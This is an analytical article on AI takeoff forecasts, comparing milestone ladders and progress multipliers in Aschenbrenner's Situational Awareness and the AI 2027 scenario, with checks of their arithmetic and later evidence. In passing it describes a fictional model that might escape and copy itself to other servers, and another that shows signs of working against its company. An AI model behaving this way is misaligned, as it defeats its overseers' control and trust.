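# Milestone ladders from superhuman coder to automated AI researcher

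## What a milestone ladder is and what its multipliers measure

A milestone ladder is an ordered list of AI capability levels, called rungs. Forecasters use these ladders to describe takeoff, the passage from AI of roughly human ability to superintelligence, which far exceeds the best humans at virtually every cognitive task. The lower rungs usually correspond to human jobs that an AI system could take over, first that of a programmer and then that of a researcher at an AI company. The upper rungs have no human equivalent, so forecasters define them by how far the AI surpasses the best human. Many ladders also include a figure for how much faster AI research would go at each rung.

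The best-known milestone ladder comes from AI 2027, a scenario about a fictional company called OpenBrain. *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), a supplement to the scenario, sets out four rungs, from a superhuman coder to artificial superintelligence, and estimates that AI would speed up research 5-fold at the lowest and 2,000-fold at the highest. For each gap between rungs, Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate how long human researchers would need to cross it unaided and how much the AI of that stage would speed them up. Splitting takeoff this way lets a sceptic reject one estimate and keep the others. It also avoids arguments over the term "artificial general intelligence", which people define in different ways. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), a later forecast from the group behind AI 2027, largely replaces that term with narrower milestones.

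Jobs make convenient rungs because people can picture the threshold they set. A chart of growing computing power has no such threshold because, as Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) points out, nobody knows how much computing power it takes to match a top researcher. But a job is a bundle of tasks, and AI may master them years apart. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, therefore listed more than sixty AI research tasks and rated each from 0, where AI adds nothing, to 5, where AI does the task from end to end with little or no human involvement. A ladder made of whole jobs is much coarser, since an AI that does nine tenths of a researcher's work is still below the researcher rung.

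The ladders focus on jobs in AI research because of a feedback loop. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) explain in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that a better AI system can help develop its successor almost immediately, whereas a better chip design can't be put to use until factories and data centres are ready. They define an "intelligence explosion" as an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of progress into months or less. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) use the phrase only for capabilities that go to infinity in finite time, which is a much stronger condition.

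### The cycle of AI research

AI research runs in a loop. A researcher chooses an experiment, someone writes the code and runs it on the company's chips, and the researcher interprets the result and chooses again. Kokotajlo and Lifland call the choosing and interpreting "experiment selection", and the coding, running and monitoring "experiment implementation". They expect AI to take over implementation first, because examples of code are plentiful and a program is easier to check than a research decision.

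In the typical month they describe, most of a company's computing power goes into one large training run. The research teams share the rest, called experiment compute, to try out ideas. Each team makes about one small training run a week, with still smaller warm-up runs to find bugs. Ideas that do well move up to larger tests, and those that continue to do well end up in the main run. Since a company can test only a fraction of its ideas, much depends on research taste, which is skill at choosing research directions and experiments and at learning from the results.

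### The progress multiplier

Each rung has a progress multiplier, which is how many times faster AI software improves with AI help than it would with human researchers alone. Kokotajlo and Lifland define it by imagining two versions of a company, one that uses AI freely to improve its algorithms and one that is not allowed to. If the first makes as much progress in one week as the second makes in N weeks, the multiplier is N. At a constant multiplier of 5, a gap between rungs that would take unaided humans ten years to cross takes two. In the forecast, however, the multiplier rises as AI approaches the next rung.

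Several conditions keep the comparison fair. Neither version of the company may increase its computing power by more than about 1%, since otherwise the multiplier would include the effect of new chips. The version without AI may still use models in what the authors call a static role, for instance as the subjects of experiments. Its human workforce grows as OpenBrain's was projected to grow without automation. Without this rule, a company could raise its multiplier by dismissing researchers, because the version without AI would also have fewer researchers and progress more slowly. The authors find these rules inelegant and ask for better ones.

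The multiplier also does not account for how good ideas tend to get harder to find. Kokotajlo and Lifland include this in the other part of their calculation, the time humans would need unaided, which grows from one gap to the next. Progress can therefore be slow despite a high multiplier if the remaining problems are hard enough.

The AI Futures Project now calls the progress multiplier "AI software R&D uplift". It differs from a measured speed-up, which is an observed or self-reported gain in output or speed. An engineer who finishes twice as many programming tasks with AI has a measured speed-up of two on those tasks. The company's progress multiplier may be much lower, because programming is only one input to research. Every progress multiplier is an estimate, because no company runs a second copy of itself without AI for comparison.

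The word "software" can also mislead, because AI improves through more computing power as well as through software progress. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* describes software progress as reducing the training compute needed for a given level of capability, through better algorithms or data. METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, combines the two into "effective compute". The two factors multiply, so their doublings add. For example, twice the computing power, with algorithms that need half as much of it, gives two doublings of effective compute, or a fourfold gain.

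Suppose that a year normally brings one doubling from hardware and one from software, two in all. If AI makes software progress 25 times faster, the year brings one doubling from hardware and 25 from software. Twenty-six doublings are 13 times the usual two, so overall progress is 13 times faster and not 25. In general, where software supplies a share *s* of normal progress and the multiplier is *m*,

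overall speed-up = (1 − *s*) + *s* × *m*.

Kokotajlo and Lifland put *s*, software's share of normal progress, at about one half. If that share were only a quarter, the same multiplier of 25 would make overall progress 7 times faster. Their forecast holds training compute constant, which removes hardware's contribution and gives 12.5 with *s* at one half. Even that figure may be too high, because algorithmic progress has historically depended on continued growth in computing power, as Cunningham and colleagues note.

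### Bottlenecks, and how better experiments get round them

Suppose a research project takes ten weeks, five for coding and five for everything else. An AI that codes 30 times faster cuts the coding to little more than a day, but the project still takes almost 5.2 weeks, which is only about 1.9 times faster. Even infinitely fast coding would make the project only twice as fast. Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law: if a fraction *p* of the work becomes *k* times faster, the whole becomes 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*k*) times faster.

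*AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*, an online essay, uses the rule to argue against the scenario's large multipliers. AI research includes activities such as cleaning data, designing evaluations and managing training runs, and nearly all of its activities must speed up for research to go a thousand or more times faster. In the discussion below the essay, its author gives the example that if AI doesn't speed up ten activities that together make up 1% of the work, research can go at most 100 times faster.

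Kokotajlo and Lifland had already answered a version of this objection. Amdahl's law limits how quickly a company completes a given set of experiments, but a company with better research taste would run different experiments. It would learn more from each cycle, and the time each step takes doesn't limit how much more. If coding in the ten-week project stays as slow as before, but AI picks an experiment from which the company learns three times as much, research goes three times faster even though the project still takes ten weeks. With faster coding as well, the two gains multiply to about 5.8.

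The essay reasonably responds that choosing better experiments is an advanced skill, which AI will probably acquire well after coding, and that real research is messier than a product of two factors. One commenter replied that the definitions of the higher rungs already settle much of this, because an AI that can do the best researcher's whole job 30 times faster leaves no slow human step. The essay's author conceded that the objection had rested mainly on a misreading of the milestones. The two largely agreed that they still disputed how long it takes to get from coder to researcher and how much a coder alone would help. Amdahl's law limits the speedup at the coder rung, where people still choose and interpret the experiments.

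Extra labour does not create extra chips, so researchers would still have to wait for experiments to finish. In the AI Futures Project's account, further gains in coding matter less and less as experiment compute runs short, and the fastest takeoffs usually depend on improving research taste, which gets more out of each experiment. Whether better taste can make up for scarce chips is unsettled. According to Chan and colleagues, the limited data suggest that software alone could not produce an intelligence explosion if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. Researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small experiments, but such experiments may reveal little about what works at the largest scale. I would not have much confidence in any large multiplier until there is better data on that question.

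### Ability, deployment and acceleration

Forecasters often judge how near AI is to the coder rung by its time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. A model with a 50% time horizon of two hours succeeds on about half of the tasks that take a skilled person two hours, however long the model needs. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that time horizons have doubled roughly every seven months since 2019, and the AI Futures Project put the more recent doubling time at about four months. Forecasters have to guess which horizon corresponds to a rung. Kokotajlo wonders whether a one-month horizon at 80% success would be enough for full automation of coding, or whether the horizon would need to be a hundred years. The test tasks also omit much of the job.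 Epoch AI contrasts training a small model with coordinating five projects at once when there is no clear criterion for success.

Some ladders use remote-worker-level competence, the ability to do fully computer-based jobs about as well as a competent employee. This standard is broader than the coder rung because it covers accounting and customer service as well as programming. It is also less demanding in one respect, because a competent employee is much less capable than the best researcher at a leading AI company.

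Employers may not use an AI that has this kind of competence. Cunningham and colleagues write that "Automatability does not imply automation", because people could keep their research jobs through regulation or slow adoption even after AI could do the work equally well at equal cost. Deployment also doesn't necessarily make research faster. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* raises the possibility that a company may have to automate more and more just to maintain its pace, if each advance is harder to find than the last. And an AI can speed up research without being a complete remote worker. For example, an AI that only writes experiment code can shorten the research cycle even if it can't do any whole job.

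Tests of ability are therefore weak evidence about speed. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes that companies also track measures such as how researchers divide their time and what share of research spending goes to capital. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a pilot study in which forecasting experts gave only an 18% probability that six years of AI progress would be compressed into two in the next few years, even assuming that AI outperforms human researchers on month-long projects.

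Self-sustaining acceleration is an even harder test. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined measure of AI ability, would have to raise research productivity by at least 15% for progress to keep accelerating without more people or computing power. Drawing on gains reported by engineers, they roughly estimate that each point has raised productivity by about 9% since coding agents appeared, though they see signs that this figure is rising.

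## Situational Awareness: the remote worker and the automated researcher as one step

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team, published *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays about the coming decade of AI. His ladder goes from the chatbots of 2024 to artificial general intelligence (AGI) by about 2027, then to superintelligence perhaps a year later. The AGI step covers both an AI that can do any remote job and one that can do an AI researcher's job. Axios (2024), in *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"*, called the 165 pages a useful synthesis of conversations in Silicon Valley but warned that they rely on a lot of speculation.

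### From chatbot to remote worker

Aschenbrenner arrives at 2027 by extrapolating effective compute, which he counts in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. In the first chapter of *Situational Awareness*, *I. From GPT-4 to AGI*, he estimates that the computing power used to train the largest models had grown by about half an order of magnitude a year, roughly threefold, and that better algorithms had added the same amount to effective compute. Between GPT-2 in 2019 and GPT-4 in 2023, effective compute grew by 4.5 to 6 orders of magnitude. He compares the gain in ability to the difference between a preschooler and a smart high-school student. He expects another 3 to 6 orders of magnitude by the end of 2027, with a best guess of about 5, and thinks a second jump like the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4 would probably produce models that outperform experts with doctorates.

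Aschenbrenner's best guess of five orders of magnitude in four years is slightly higher than his own figures support. His two trends, each half an order of magnitude a year, add up to four. To reach five, he needs either faster algorithmic progress or a training cluster costing $100 billion or more, which he calls plausible rather than very likely. The comparison with schoolchildren is weaker still, because passing exams is very different from working for weeks without help.

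He fills that gap with "unhobbling", his term for removing simple limitations that stop a model from using abilities it already has. One change would let a model take in a company's documents, messages and code, as a new employee does in the first month. Another would let it work for longer. If a person thinks at about 100 tokens (word fragments) a minute, the few hundred tokens that GPT-4 could use coherently correspond to a few minutes of thought, and millions of tokens correspond to several months. The model would also have to use a computer as people do, working with email, video calls and ordinary software.

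Aschenbrenner calls the result a "drop-in remote worker". It would join a company like a new hire, message its colleagues and spend weeks finishing a large project on its own. The term describes an AI that is as competent as a remote worker and also easy to adopt. Employers must rebuild their workflows around a weaker AI, but they could give this one an existing job. He therefore expects its economic effect to come rather suddenly, while many firms are still adapting to earlier models. *Building AI research fleets*, an online essay, rejects this picture for research. It compares automating research to the industrial revolution, which broke the craftsman's work into specialised tasks instead of producing mechanical craftsmen. If this comparison is right, companies could speed up research a great deal by reorganising it around AIs that could not replace any one employee.

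### Why the researcher shares the rung

The first chapter defines AGI in one place as an AI that can automate basically all cognitive jobs, by which Aschenbrenner means all jobs that people could do remotely, and in another as an AI that can fully do the work of an AI researcher or engineer. He can treat the two as nearly the same because he expects larger and better-trained models to supply expert intelligence at about the same time as unhobbling lets them work like employees. An automated researcher would then be one very intelligent remote worker among many.

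If the trends mature at different times, the remote worker and the automated researcher become separate steps. An AI with ordinary ability could run a payroll department but be useless as a frontier researcher, while one with uneven skills might do research long before it could handle every remote job. Aschenbrenner allows for the second case and thinks automating AI research would be enough, since the automated researchers could then remove whatever still prevented AI from doing the other jobs.

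He expects this soon because the researcher's job is simple to describe and involves no physical work. The second chapter of *Situational Awareness*, *II. From AGI to Superintelligence*, describes the job as reading the literature and then repeating a cycle of question, experiment and interpretation. A biologist may have to wait for laboratory work or human trials, but an AI researcher can do everything "fully virtually". He adds that AI researchers know their own job well and have strong commercial reasons to train models to do it.

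Situational Awareness also points out that some of the field's major advances were very simple. One was to add a layer's input back to its output, and another corrected a mistake in earlier work on scaling. But a one-line change can still be hard to find, because researchers have to pick it out from thousands of others that don't help.

### A hundred million researchers

Aschenbrenner estimates the size of the automated workforce from the price of running a model. He assumes the equivalent of tens of millions of Nvidia A100 chips by 2027, at about $1 an hour each. At GPT-4 Turbo's price of $0.03 per thousand tokens, a dollar buys about 33,000 tokens, so 30 million chips would generate roughly a trillion tokens an hour. A person thinking at 100 tokens a minute produces 6,000 an hour. The chips' output would equal that of nearly 170 million people, which he rounds to 200 million. He then sets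 half the chips aside for experiments, which leaves the equivalent of 100 million people.

A company can also run fewer copies at higher speed. Aschenbrenner uses an estimate by Jacob Steinhardt that *k*³ copies of a model can be exchanged for one copy that runs *k*² times faster. With *k* = 5, a company gives up 125 copies for one that is 25 times faster. If 100 million copies start at 5 times human speed, they become 800,000 faster ones that run at 125 times human speed. From this he gets about a million researchers at about 100 times human speed.

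The starting figure of 100 million copies seems too high, because it counts human-equivalents, measured by output. At 5 times human speed, only 20 million copies would produce that much. Trading copies for speed at the same rate would then leave 160,000 fast researchers, not a million. Aschenbrenner also predicts 100 million researchers who each work at 100 times human speed, which would require large further gains in efficiency. He expects the automated researchers to find these gains quickly, because Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash ran about ten times faster than the original GPT-4 after only a year, with similar scores on reasoning tests.

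The multiplier is much more modest. At half an order of magnitude a year, algorithms improve by five orders of magnitude in a decade, and he thinks automated researchers could probably achieve this in a year or less, which is a progress multiplier of at least 10. If computing power kept growing at its usual pace, effective compute would rise by 5.5 orders of magnitude in that year instead of one, so overall AI progress would be about 5.5 times faster, leaving unhobbling aside.

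Aschenbrenner calls it conservative to assume that a million times more research effort would speed up progress tenfold. The estimate allows for steeply diminishing returns, but the arithmetic doesn't show why the speedup should be 10 rather than 3 or 30. The figure is a judgement about how much more a huge workforce could get out of the same chips. It therefore depends heavily on how efficiently researchers can run experiments, and would barely change if the headcount were off by a factor of five.

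### The bottlenecks he concedes

Aschenbrenner considers the shortage of experiment compute the most important obstacle, but he argues in *Situational Awareness* that automated researchers would only have to use the same chips ten times more efficiently. They could test ideas on small models, and any gain in efficiency would free chips for more tests. They could also waste less compute by preventing bugs and running only informative experiments. Colleagues at AI companies agreed with him that this could cut the compute needed for most projects by a factor of 3 to 10.

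Those savings would reach 10 only at the top of the range, so Aschenbrenner's argument also requires small experiments to reliably predict results at large scale. *Could advanced AI accelerate the pace of AI progress?* cautions that some new algorithms work at large scale but not at small scale. Aschenbrenner hopes that automated researchers would develop a science of making such predictions, which is possible but assumes they would solve a hard research problem.

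Aschenbrenner credits the best counterargument to a friend, James Bradbury. Tens of thousands of academics work on machine learning, yet perhaps a thousand people at the leading companies account for most frontier progress, which suggests that chips are scarcer than talent. Aschenbrenner answers that few of the academics work on large language models, and those few lack the companies' unpublished knowledge. This makes academia a poor test of how much compute limits progress, but it doesn't show that the limit is weak.

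He accepts, too, that the last tenth of a researcher's job may be the hardest to automate, which brings Amdahl's law into play. He expects this to cost a couple of years at most, and gives a slower timetable to allow for it:

| Period | State of AI | Effect on speed |
|---|---|---|
| 2026/27 | Almost an automated engineer, with blind spots elsewhere | Work goes 1.5 to 2 times faster |
| 2027/28 | Almost an automated researcher, able to do more than 90% of the job | Progress goes at least 3 times faster |
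| 2028/29 | Full automation, leading to superintelligence | Progress goes at least 10 times faster |

This timetable separates the engineer from the researcher, much as later ladders do.

Ideas also get harder to find, which could slow progress. Aschenbrenner replies that algorithms improved about a hundredfold in four years while the research staff of a leading company grew perhaps tenfold. If so, a hundredfold improvement in algorithms could support a hundred times more automated researchers, but the next hundredfold improvement would need only ten times more, so the process would sustain itself. Even if it didn't, he argues, a millionfold increase in research effort would produce a large one-off gain.

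The calculation, however, leaves out the growth in computing power. By the estimates Situational Awareness uses elsewhere, training compute rose 3,000- to 10,000-fold from GPT-2 to GPT-4. If that growth helped researchers find better algorithms, the hundredfold improvement did not come from the tenfold growth in staff alone. In a one-year explosion the workforce would grow enormously but the stock of chips would not, so the returns could be much worse than the calculation implies. This objection is weaker against the one-off gain.

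### What follows from a virtual job

Even if frontier research happens entirely on a computer, which the task lists discussed later help to test, that alone doesn't show it will be automated early. Automating a virtual job doesn't require robots, and a company can copy a system that does the job well onto every suitable chip. But work that needs only a computer can still be hard to do well, as writing a novel is for most people.

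Rare judgement is the clearest gap between the remote worker and the automated researcher. AI researchers interviewed for Owen's *Automation of AI R&D* (2024) considered engineering easier to automate than coming up with ideas. An intern at a leading company told Aschenbrenner that they kept suggesting experiments whose results a senior researcher said were already predictable. Aschenbrenner tells the story to show how much compute good intuition can save, and he expects AI to acquire such intuition by training on the outcomes of millions of experiments. But the intern and the senior researcher do the same virtual job, so an AI could match the intern at every remote task and still be far below the senior researcher. Running those millions of experiments would also use the same scarce chips.

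Some evidence supports Aschenbrenner's account of the job. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, describes AI agents that proposed ideas, ran experiments and improved on them while working on how to train a strong model under a weaker model's supervision. The agents outperformed human researchers and carried out the cycle he describes, although on a single problem that people had set for them.

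A lack of trust can also delay a virtual worker. A large training run takes months, and managers have to decide whether an AI's proposal deserves that much computing power. Aschenbrenner expects a period in which AI systems can almost replace engineers but still need supervision. During that period, research can go only as fast as people can check the systems' work or become willing to accept it unchecked.

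### The forecast in late 2026

The dates for some of the predictions in *Situational Awareness* have now arrived. Aschenbrenner wrote that machines would "outpace many college graduates" by 2025/26 (quoted in The Free Press' *Who Should Control AI's Most Dangerous Secrets?*). This prediction is too vague to grade, because he already believed in 2024 that GPT-4 could pass most college aptitude tests, and he gave no measure for other kinds of work. The predicted change from chatbots to agents is easier to confirm, since systems such as the one Wen and colleagues built now run experiments themselves.

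The first line of the slower timetable has held up well so far. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises a METR assessment of Anthropic from November 2026. METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3, and that AI probably caused most of the acceleration. On the central estimate, AI alone would have made progress 1.5 to 2 times faster. Aschenbrenner applied those figures to the speed of work and expected progress to accelerate only gradually, so Anthropic may be slightly ahead of his timetable. But the range is wide and the estimate covers only one company.

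The deadline for Aschenbrenner's main prediction, that an AI will be able to do an AI researcher's whole job by the end of 2027, has not yet passed. He repeated much of the forecast in a letter to investors in November 2026. According to Mint's *From Nvidia to gold, why this 25-year-old investor sees a $500 trillion wealth wipeout coming*, he expects three years of progress in 2027 and expects Anthropic's Claude to automate 95% of the company's research work by November 2027. Both figures are close to the second line of his slower timetable. But Dina (2026), who had not reviewed the letter, reports in *Aschenbrenner investor letter sees 'full-on superintelligence' in 2028* that he still predicts "full-on superintelligence" in 2028, the date in his faster timetable.

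Aschenbrenner has a large stake in being right. Hindustan Times' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's letter is wacky—and important* reports that Anthropic is one of his fund's biggest investments and that he is married to the chief of staff of Anthropic's chief executive. Others have moved towards his view. Earlier in 2026, Patel would have put superintelligence most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), he writes that AIs as good as the best human AI researchers are at most a couple of years away, and that automating research will compress a great deal of progress into a single year. Patel's agreement is not fully independent, since he introduced Aschenbrenner as a friend in a 2024 interview, *Leopold Aschenbrenner*, and has shared office space with the fund. He also cites METR's assessment as evidence, however.

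## AI 2027: four rungs from coder to superintelligence

Aschenbrenner put the remote worker and the automated researcher on the same rung. AI 2027, published in April 2025, gives them different dates and adds two rungs above the researcher. Its authors include Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and the forecaster Eli Lifland, and the blogger Scott Alexander rewrote their material as a story. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. The story follows OpenBrain, a fictional AI company, month by month, and the *Takeoff Forecast* supplement defines the rungs precisely.

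### The four definitions

The lowest rung is the superhuman coder (SC). Under Kokotajlo and Lifland's definition, a company with an SC can use 5% of its computing power to run 30 times as many AI agents as it has human researchers. These agents must, on average, finish the coding tasks of AI research 30 times faster than the company's best coder. A company with 1,000 researchers could therefore run 30,000 agents. If the work divided perfectly among them, they would produce as much code as 900,000 copies of its best coder.

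Speed here means how quickly an agent finishes a task. An agent that thinks only ten times faster than a person would qualify if it also needed a third as many steps. The agents' expertise must also be varied enough to match the company's other top coders, who have different specialities.

An AI can code as well as the best human and still fall short of this standard if it is too slow or expensive. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), another supplement to the scenario, treats cost and speed as a separate hurdle. Lifland estimated that an AI that can do an AI company's coding projects at human cost and speed would be 6.9 months from clearing it at the 2024 rate of progress, with an 80% interval of one month to four years.

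The superhuman AI researcher (SAR) meets the same numerical requirements as the superhuman coder (SC), but for the best human researcher's whole job, including choosing experiments. Because that job includes coding, the SC can't arrive after the SAR.

Kokotajlo and Lifland require the superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR) to surpass the company's best researcher by twice the gap between its median and best researchers. They measure the gap in doublings of the value of a researcher's labour. If the best researcher's labour is worth four times the median's, the gap is two doublings, so the SIAR must be four doublings above the best researcher. Its labour is then worth 16 times the best researcher's and 64 times the median's. If the gap were measured by subtraction instead, it would be three times the value of the median's labour, and the SIAR's labour would need to be worth only 10 times the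 median's, or two and a half times the best researcher's.

Kokotajlo and Lifland do not word the rule quite consistently. They also describe the SIAR as "2 doublings more" above the best researcher than the best is above the median, which matches the rule only if the best researcher is worth exactly four times the median. If the best were worth eight times the median, doubling the gap would make the SIAR 64 times as good as the best researcher, while adding two doublings would make it 32 times as good. They probably intend the first calculation, because they state elsewhere that the gap is twice as large on a logarithmic scale.

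Artificial superintelligence (ASI) extends this to every cognitive task. Kokotajlo and Lifland introduce it as roughly a SAR for all such tasks, but then apply the SIAR's standard of twice the gap. They measure that gap between the best professional and the median of the whole profession, rather than the median at one company. The median AI researcher worldwide is presumably weaker than the median at a leading company, which would widen the gap and require an ASI to be better than a SIAR even at AI research.

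### Why a coder may lack research taste

An SC need not be good at choosing experiments, since research decisions are harder to check than code and offer fewer examples to learn from. AI 2027 adds that feedback takes longer to arrive, because a company may not know for months whether a line of research was worth pursuing. AIs would have the advantages of knowing the literature and producing ideas quickly and cheaply, but AI 2027 predicts that their weaknesses would outweigh these.

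Kokotajlo and Lifland suggest ways to train the missing skill. An AI could predict an experiment's result before the experiment is run, or a model with no knowledge of the past six months could predict that period's breakthroughs. They worry that many such exercises would lack reliable answers to grade against. But some coding tasks, such as writing clean code that does what a scientist meant, have the same problem, and whatever solved it for the AI coder might also work for the AI researcher.

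The takeoff supplement assumes that the first SC's research taste would match the 25th percentile of the company's researchers, while Lifland and Jurkovic expect it to reach at least the 50th. In the story, OpenBrain's model is already at the 25th percentile in January 2027, two months before the company has an SC.

Kokotajlo and Lifland give a 15% chance that the first superhuman coder is already a superhuman AI researcher or very close to one. Their main reason is that people are bad at predicting which skills will be hard for machines. The classic example is Moravec's paradox, the finding that reasoning tests were easier for computers than the perception and movement skills of a small child. Training in coding might also carry over to research. It's also possible that great engineers and great scientists plan and recover from mistakes in similar ways and differ mainly in knowledge, which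 an AI could learn quickly.

They divide the other 85% by what the AI still lacks, and estimate how long people would need to supply it without AI help:

| What the first SC needs to become a SAR | Probability | Median time for people working without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, or very little | 15% | 0 years |
| New training tasks that need no more computing power than the SC's | 25% | 2 years |
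| New training tasks that need more computing power | 30% | About 5 years |
| A scientific advance, such as learning from much less data | 30% | About 5 years |

With AI speeding up the work, the simulation gives a median of about four months from SC to SAR. The probabilities are guesses, but the 15% chance that the first SC is already a SAR matters for the argument about bottlenecks. In that case, human judgement would never become the slow step that Amdahl's law predicts at the coder rung.

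### From Agent-1 to Agent-5

In late 2025, OpenBrain finishes training Agent-1 and uses it for its own research. AI 2027 puts the progress multiplier at 1.5 by early 2026, when OpenBrain releases the model to the public. Agent-1 solves well-specified coding problems extremely quickly but is bad at even simple long tasks, such as beating a video game it hasn't played before. By January 2027, the latest version of Agent-1 doubles the pace of algorithmic progress, and its successor, Agent-2, triples it. Agent-2 designs and implements experiments almost as well as the top human experts, so each researcher becomes the manager of a team of AIs.

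OpenBrain reaches the SC rung in March 2027 with Agent-3. It runs 200,000 copies, which AI 2027 equates to 50,000 of the best human coders working at 30 times normal speed. According to a footnote, however, each coder requires about eight copies, so 200,000 copies would equal only 25,000 coders. Even with 50,000 coders, the multiplier is only 4, because extra coding brings diminishing returns.

By June the multiplier is 10. The best human researchers no longer write code, but some of their taste and planning ability is still hard to replicate. Without any people, research would go half as fast. That is still about five times as fast as people could manage without AI, but it means Agent-3 is not yet a SAR.

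The date of the SAR is less clear. The scenario's milestone table puts it in August, when the multiplier reaches 25, but the August chapter is about geopolitics and introduces no new model. The September chapter is titled "Agent-4, the Superhuman AI Researcher". By then a single copy of Agent-4 running at human speed is better at AI research than any person, OpenBrain has 300,000 copies that think about 50 times faster than people, and the multiplier is 50. The simplest reading is that OpenBrain reaches the SAR rung in August and Agent-4 is already well above it by September.

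Agent-5 follows in November and closely fits the definition of a SIAR. It is twice as far beyond the best human at AI research as that person is beyond a typical OpenBrain scientist. The table dates ASI to December, but the story doesn't describe Agent-5 as far beyond human geniuses in every field until mid-2028. In November it hasn't been explicitly trained in other fields, although it can quickly teach itself to exceed their top experts.

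The November and December dates belong to the scenario's "race" ending, in which an oversight committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4 despite signs that it is working against the company. AI 2027 also has a "slowdown" ending, which branches off at the same vote.

| Rung | Date in the story | Median date in the supplement | Multiplier in the story | Multiplier in the supplement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
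| SC | March 2027 | March 2027 (assumed) | 4 | 5 |
| SAR | August 2027 | July 2027 | 25 in August, 50 in September | 25 |
| SIAR | November 2027 | November 2027 | None given in the text | 250 |
| ASI | December 2027 | April 2028 | None given in the text | 2,000 |

The story therefore reaches ASI four months before the supplement's median date. That difference is small compared with the supplement's 80% interval for ASI, which runs from June 2027 to after 2100. The multipliers of 10 in June and 50 in September fit the supplement's gradual rise between rungs. The supplement's figures come largely from small surveys and guesses.

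The story also converts these multipliers into overall progress a little conservatively. It halves them, so 4 becomes 2 and 10 becomes 5, whereas the formula given earlier yields 2.5 and 5.5.

### The cheap remote worker

The general remote worker appears in July 2027, in a chapter titled "The Cheap Remote Worker". This is four months after the coder and a month or two before the researcher. Trailing companies have released models almost as good as OpenBrain's automated coder from January. OpenBrain responds by announcing that it has achieved AGI and releasing Agent-3-mini, which is less capable than Agent-3 but costs a tenth as much and is still better than the typical OpenBrain employee.

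But the remote worker isn't a rung. Unlike the SC and the SAR, it has no definition, arrival estimate or multiplier in AI 2027. July is also just the date of a product release. Agent-3 has existed since March, and if a weaker version of it is useful for remote jobs, Agent-3 itself could probably do many of them before July. The order in the story mainly reflects when OpenBrain decides to sell a cheap model, so it is weak evidence that AI will master coding before other remote work.

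Agent-3-mini is less of a "drop-in" worker than the one Aschenbrenner describes. Companies nearly stop hiring new programmers, and almost every white-collar profession has several start-ups promising to disrupt it. Yet there has never been a better time to be a consultant who helps businesses integrate AI, which suggests that employers can't just give the model an existing job without help.

OpenBrain keeps its strongest models inside the company. It withholds Agent-2 partly because the model might be able to escape and copy itself to other servers, and partly because it would rather use the model for research. AI 2027 adds in a footnote that OpenBrain has little reason to release a model that is still improving quickly with further training. Apart from the spies, only about 200 OpenBrain researchers and 50 government officials know everything Agent-2 can do. OpenBrain keeps Agent-3 in-house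 too. By September the public has a cheap remote worker while OpenBrain has hundreds of thousands of superhuman researchers, so anyone judging AI progress by the products on sale would place it at least one rung too low.

A long lead makes such a secret easier to keep. *AI 2027* places OpenBrain's competitors 3 to 9 months behind. In early 2026, the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) put the real lead among top American companies at 0 to 2 months. With rivals that close, a company that withheld its best model for half a year would risk losing its customers.

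### The authors' own dates

The scenario's dates were earlier than its authors' median estimates, the dates they considered an even bet. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland recalled that the timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing. By publication, 2027 was only their modal (single most likely) year, and their medians were somewhat later. The median can be later than the mode because AI might arrive decades after the most likely year but can't arrive decades before it.

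Lifland and Jurkovic published their medians for the superhuman coder (SC) alongside the scenario. Lifland's was 2030, with an 80% interval from 2026 to after 2050, and Jurkovic's was 2028. Three professional forecasters from the firm FutureSearch had a combined median of 2033. Lifland's two models had given 2027 and 2028, but his own median was later because he added time for factors they left out. He revised the models in May 2025 after criticism, which moved their results to 2029 and 2030.

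The takeoff supplement's dates are therefore conditional. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated how quickly the later rungs would follow if a company had an SC in March 2027, but did not predict that one would. The scenario's account of 2027 was roughly their median guess for how AI would go from doing most of a research engineer's job to surpassing people at everything, though they thought this transition could plausibly happen up to five times faster or slower.

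### How the scenario has compared with events

In February 2026 the AI Futures Project compared the scenario's predictions for 2025 with what had happened. On quantitative measures, AI had progressed at about 65% of the predicted pace. Seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, so the graders averaged by category to keep that subject from dominating the result. A plain average of all 15 would have given 75%.

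The predictions varied widely in accuracy. The best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, was 74.5% in mid-2025, below the predicted 85%. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. The time horizon for coding, measured at 80% success, grew at 1.04 times the pace of a central run of the forecasting model, but at 0.66 times the pace of the original scenario's curve, which contained an error.

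The scenario's takeoff begins in January 2027, 21 months after publication. At 65% of the scenario's pace, those 21 months become about 32, so the takeoff would begin at the end of 2027. The same calculation puts superintelligence in mid-2029. However, the graders expected computing power and research staff to grow more slowly in the coming years, and after allowing for this they moved the whole takeoff to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

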